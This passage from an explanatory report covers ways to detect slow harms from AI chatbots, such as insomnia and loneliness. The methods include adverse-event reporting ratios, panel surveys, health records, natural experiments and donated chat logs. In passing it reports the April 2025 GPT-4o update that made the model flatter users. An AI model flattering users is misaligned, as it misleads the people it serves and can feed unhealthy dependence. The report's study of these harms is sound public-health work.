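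Unlike an incident database, which collects news about many systems, this scheme would collect people's ordinary experiences with a single system. One person sleeping badly after evenings with a companion chatbot is not news, but 60 such reports might be worth investigating. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

### A reporting ratio, worked through

Suppose a regulator has received 2,000 reports about one companion chatbot, and 60 of them mention insomnia. It has another 9,000 reports about all other chatbots, and 90 of those mention insomnia. Drug-safety analysts would calculate a proportional reporting ratio:

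(60 / 2,000) / (90 / 9,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Insomnia makes up three times as large a share of this product's reports as it does of the other products' reports. The margin of error for that ratio runs from about 2.2 to 4.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio is a signal worth investigating if it is at least 2, rests on at least three cases, and passes a statistical test.

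The ratio does not account for the number of users, so it does not mean that this product's users are three times as likely to lose sleep. The 60 reports could come from 100,000 users or 100 million, and nobody knows how many others slept badly without reporting it.

Unrelated complaints also affect the ratio. If the company fixes a billing fault and 1,000 complaints about bills disappear, insomnia will appear in 60 of the remaining 1,000 reports. The ratio then rises to 6, even though no one's sleep has worsened. The method can also miss a harm that all the products share. If every chatbot caused insomnia and it made up 3% of the reports on each, the ratio would be 1.

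Publicity can distort the result even more. Suppose a newspaper links the product to insomnia, and 100 users who already slept badly file reports. Insomnia now appears in 160 of 2,100 reports, or 7.6%, and the ratio rises to 7.6. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the ratio using only reports filed before the article. If the ratio was already high, the article cannot be the cause.

Whether people talk about a problem also depends partly on how shareable it is. Dai and colleagues note that the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users suited social media because it affected all kinds of people and produced funny or alarming screenshots. They expect many serious flaws to be less shareable, including those that affect only a small group.

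A formal reporting scheme would help with problems that people can't share, but only if someone suspects the product. Dai and colleagues would also let users' loved ones file reports, so the sister of the man in the companion case could describe a change he had not noticed. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues doubt that complaints and reports of serious events alone will be enough to monitor generative AI in healthcare.

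Reporting schemes work best for harms that closely follow a dated event, as heart inflammation did after vaccination. They are therefore better at detecting sudden harms, such as distress when a company retires a model, than gradual ones, such as a slow loss of friends.

### Surveys that follow the same people

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, often for many years, so it can record a gradual change even if nobody complains. In Britain, *Understanding Society* has interviewed members of the same households every year since 2009. Its long-standing members described their lives more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, whereas a company's records of a user start only when that person signs up.

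Existing panels can be large enough to detect small effects. If 22% of a panel's 20,000 members used chatbots for mental health advice, researchers could compare those 4,400 users with the other 15,600 members. By the formula used earlier, they could detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations (SD).

Finding the cause is harder. Researchers can compare people with their own earlier answers, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as lifelong shyness but not of new events. The man in the companion case had just moved to a new city, and the move alone could have ended his evenings with friends and led him to the chatbot. A yearly interview would record the move, the loneliness and the chatbot use without showing which came first. Monthly questions about hours of use, sleep and social life would help, though members might tire of answering them.

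### Health records

Health records cover far more people than any survey panel, and nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. They contain diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, but rarely any information about chatbot use.

That omission can hide a substantial harm. Suppose five million of a country's 50 million adults use a chatbot that raises yearly mental health admissions from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 users, as in the earlier example. Total admissions rise from 50,000 to 51,000, a 2% increase that could easily pass for ordinary variation between years.

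If hospitals asked every patient about chatbot use, they would find that users made up 6,000 of the 51,000 admissions, or 11.8%, compared with 10% of adults. That difference would be a reason to investigate, though confounding could explain it. Hospitals would also need a reliable survey of how many adults use the product.

Records miss anyone who does not seek care, probably including the man in the companion case. They are also spread across organisations. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, would like monitoring to cover users' long-term health outcomes, but warn that separate data systems may limit this.

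### How Facebook's spread became an experiment

In a natural experiment, some people happen to get a product before others, and researchers compare the two groups. Facebook's early growth created one, because the site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other American colleges one after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) collected the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges and combined them with a national survey of students' health.

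Students' mental health was changing anyway, so the researchers could not just compare students before and after Facebook arrived. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 25% to 29% at colleges that have just received Facebook, and from 25% to 27% over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both sets of colleges would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

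Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect seemed to grow with longer exposure, as a gradual harm would. Their evidence suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were a cause.

The study measured how access to Facebook affected a whole college, including students who never joined. This is an advantage over a trial that gives an app to scattered volunteers, because a social product can also affect the people around its users. But early Facebook was a directory of fellow students, so the study's estimate can't be applied to today's platforms, let alone chatbots. The paper also appeared 18 years after the launch, too late to change the product those students had used.

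### Are there natural experiments with chatbots?

ChatGPT opened to the public in most countries at once, so researchers can't compare colleges that had it with colleges still waiting for it, as they could with Facebook. The closest equivalent would be a university system that introduced an AI assistant on different campuses in different academic terms. However, many students would already be using chatbots. If the launch raised the share of users from 60% to 70%, and using a chatbot worsened loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), the campus average would change by only 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take about 157,000 students in each group.

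Sudden losses of access may be more informative. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools to bypass the block also rose, so some people probably never lost access. Researchers could look for changes in sleep or social contact in the same way, if a survey panel happened to be asking about them at the time.

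An outage could show how distressed heavy users are without the service, or how well they work unaided, but it lasts only hours, which is too short for anyone to rebuild a friendship.

Age limits allow another comparison. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. If those conversations had been harming teenagers' sleep, the sleep of 17-year-old users should have improved relative to that of 18-year-old users. The comparison would be imperfect because teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, and many leave school at about 18. It would still help separate the effect of the product from the reasons people choose it.

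### Getting hold of the conversations

None of these methods shows what a chatbot said to the people affected. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how much access different auditors usually have. Company teams can examine the whole system, including its training. Regulators and trusted auditors may see some documents or logs. Independent researchers can usually only type messages and read the replies, so they learn only how a model responds to their own test accounts. European law gives approved researchers some access to data from very large platforms, but this helps only if the chatbot counts as one.

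More access would not settle every dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged it biased because of how its errors affected Black defendants, while the developer judged it fair by a different standard. A company and its critics could similarly disagree over chat logs if one side measured hours of use and the other users' satisfaction. They would need to agree on which outcome to measure before looking at the data.

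Users can donate their chat logs to researchers without going through the company. A team at Stanford analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. These logs can show in detail how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose people who had already reported harm.

Donated chat histories would be much more useful if they came from a panel of several thousand ordinary people, because researchers could match members' hours of use with their later answers about sleep and friends. The man's export would show that his evening chats grew longer over five months, which he might not remember. Software on each member's device could send only the dates, times and message lengths, so that nobody had to read the conversations. But people with the most private or troubled histories may still be the least willing to donate them.

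### Treating chatbots as a public health question

The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new group, is trying to organise this work. Its first conference, in October 2026, brought together psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups (Chatterjee, 2026, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*). It was held at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*).

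SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, including dependence, social relationships and child development. They also planned to share research infrastructure and to write and keep updating a literature review. The shared infrastructure could help most, since most university teams can't afford a long panel study.

The conference produced an agenda but no new evidence of harm. One speaker, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, declared "a public health emergency", but nobody has measured the rate of harm, which would be necessary to support that claim. The coalition's literature review describes the group as a joint effort between research and advocacy, and its members include campaigners such as Fairplay (2026). Campaigners can draw attention to people whom companies overlook. Their involvement also makes it more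 important to publish study plans in advance, as does the involvement of companies with the opposite interest.

One of the organisers, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state. According to SmarterArticles, about two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A single survey cannot show whether chatbots caused that preference. Surveying the same pupils each year would show whether the preference grows, and whether it comes before or after they lose friends.

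Specialists at a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 also recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. They wanted the tracking to cover all generative AI, not just products sold for mental health.

Williams and Scurrell would monitor different things in different age groups. For teenagers, they suggest measuring how long they take to stop using a system and how much of their contact is with AI rather than people. For people aged 18 to 25, they would track how well they perform without AI, since many are still learning their profession. For those over 65, they would check whether AI replaces human company and whether their trust in it still matches its accuracy. These choices rest largely on developmental theory. Williams and Scurrell treat the claim that AI displaces skills people are still learning as a hypothesis to test.

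Monitoring of children has to begin early. Survey data in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) show that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot, and nearly three-quarters have by 13. A study that first measured children at 13 would have few non-users for comparison and no record of most users' lives before they started using chatbots.

Public health agencies often have to act before they have reliable figures on how common a problem is. Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels place each type of AI harm in one of six phases, from no evidence that it occurs, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. Each phase would call for a different response, such as closer monitoring, compulsory reporting or audits. A panel would struggle to place chatbot dependence, because nobody knows whether cases are growing faster than chatbot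 use.

Premature claims can also mislead people. Four days after a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a study.

*From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes a public health framework for laws on companion chatbots, with particular attention to children. To recall a product, however, a regulator would need evidence against that specific product. The table compares how the methods could contribute to that evidence.

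| Method | Harms it can show | How soon | Who must cooperate | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Those that lead to a death, a lawsuit or another reportable event | Days to months after the event | Journalists and people who submit articles | Harm without an event |
| Adverse-event reports | Symptoms that people notice and link to a product | Weeks to months, once a scheme exists | Users, families, doctors and a body that acts on reports | Harm that nobody suspects, and distortion by publicity |
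| Panel surveys | Slow changes in loneliness, sleep or social life | A year or more | Members and long-term funders | Life events that change both wellbeing and chatbot use |
| Health records | Diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions | Months to years | Health services, and patients if asked about chatbots | People who never seek care |
| Natural experiments | Average effects of gaining or losing access | Days for a sudden loss of access, years for slow effects | Whoever holds data on people's lives | Small effects when most people already have access |
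| Donated chat histories | Growing use and changes in conversations | As soon as users share them | Users, and companies that allow exports | Effects outside the chat, and people unwilling to donate |
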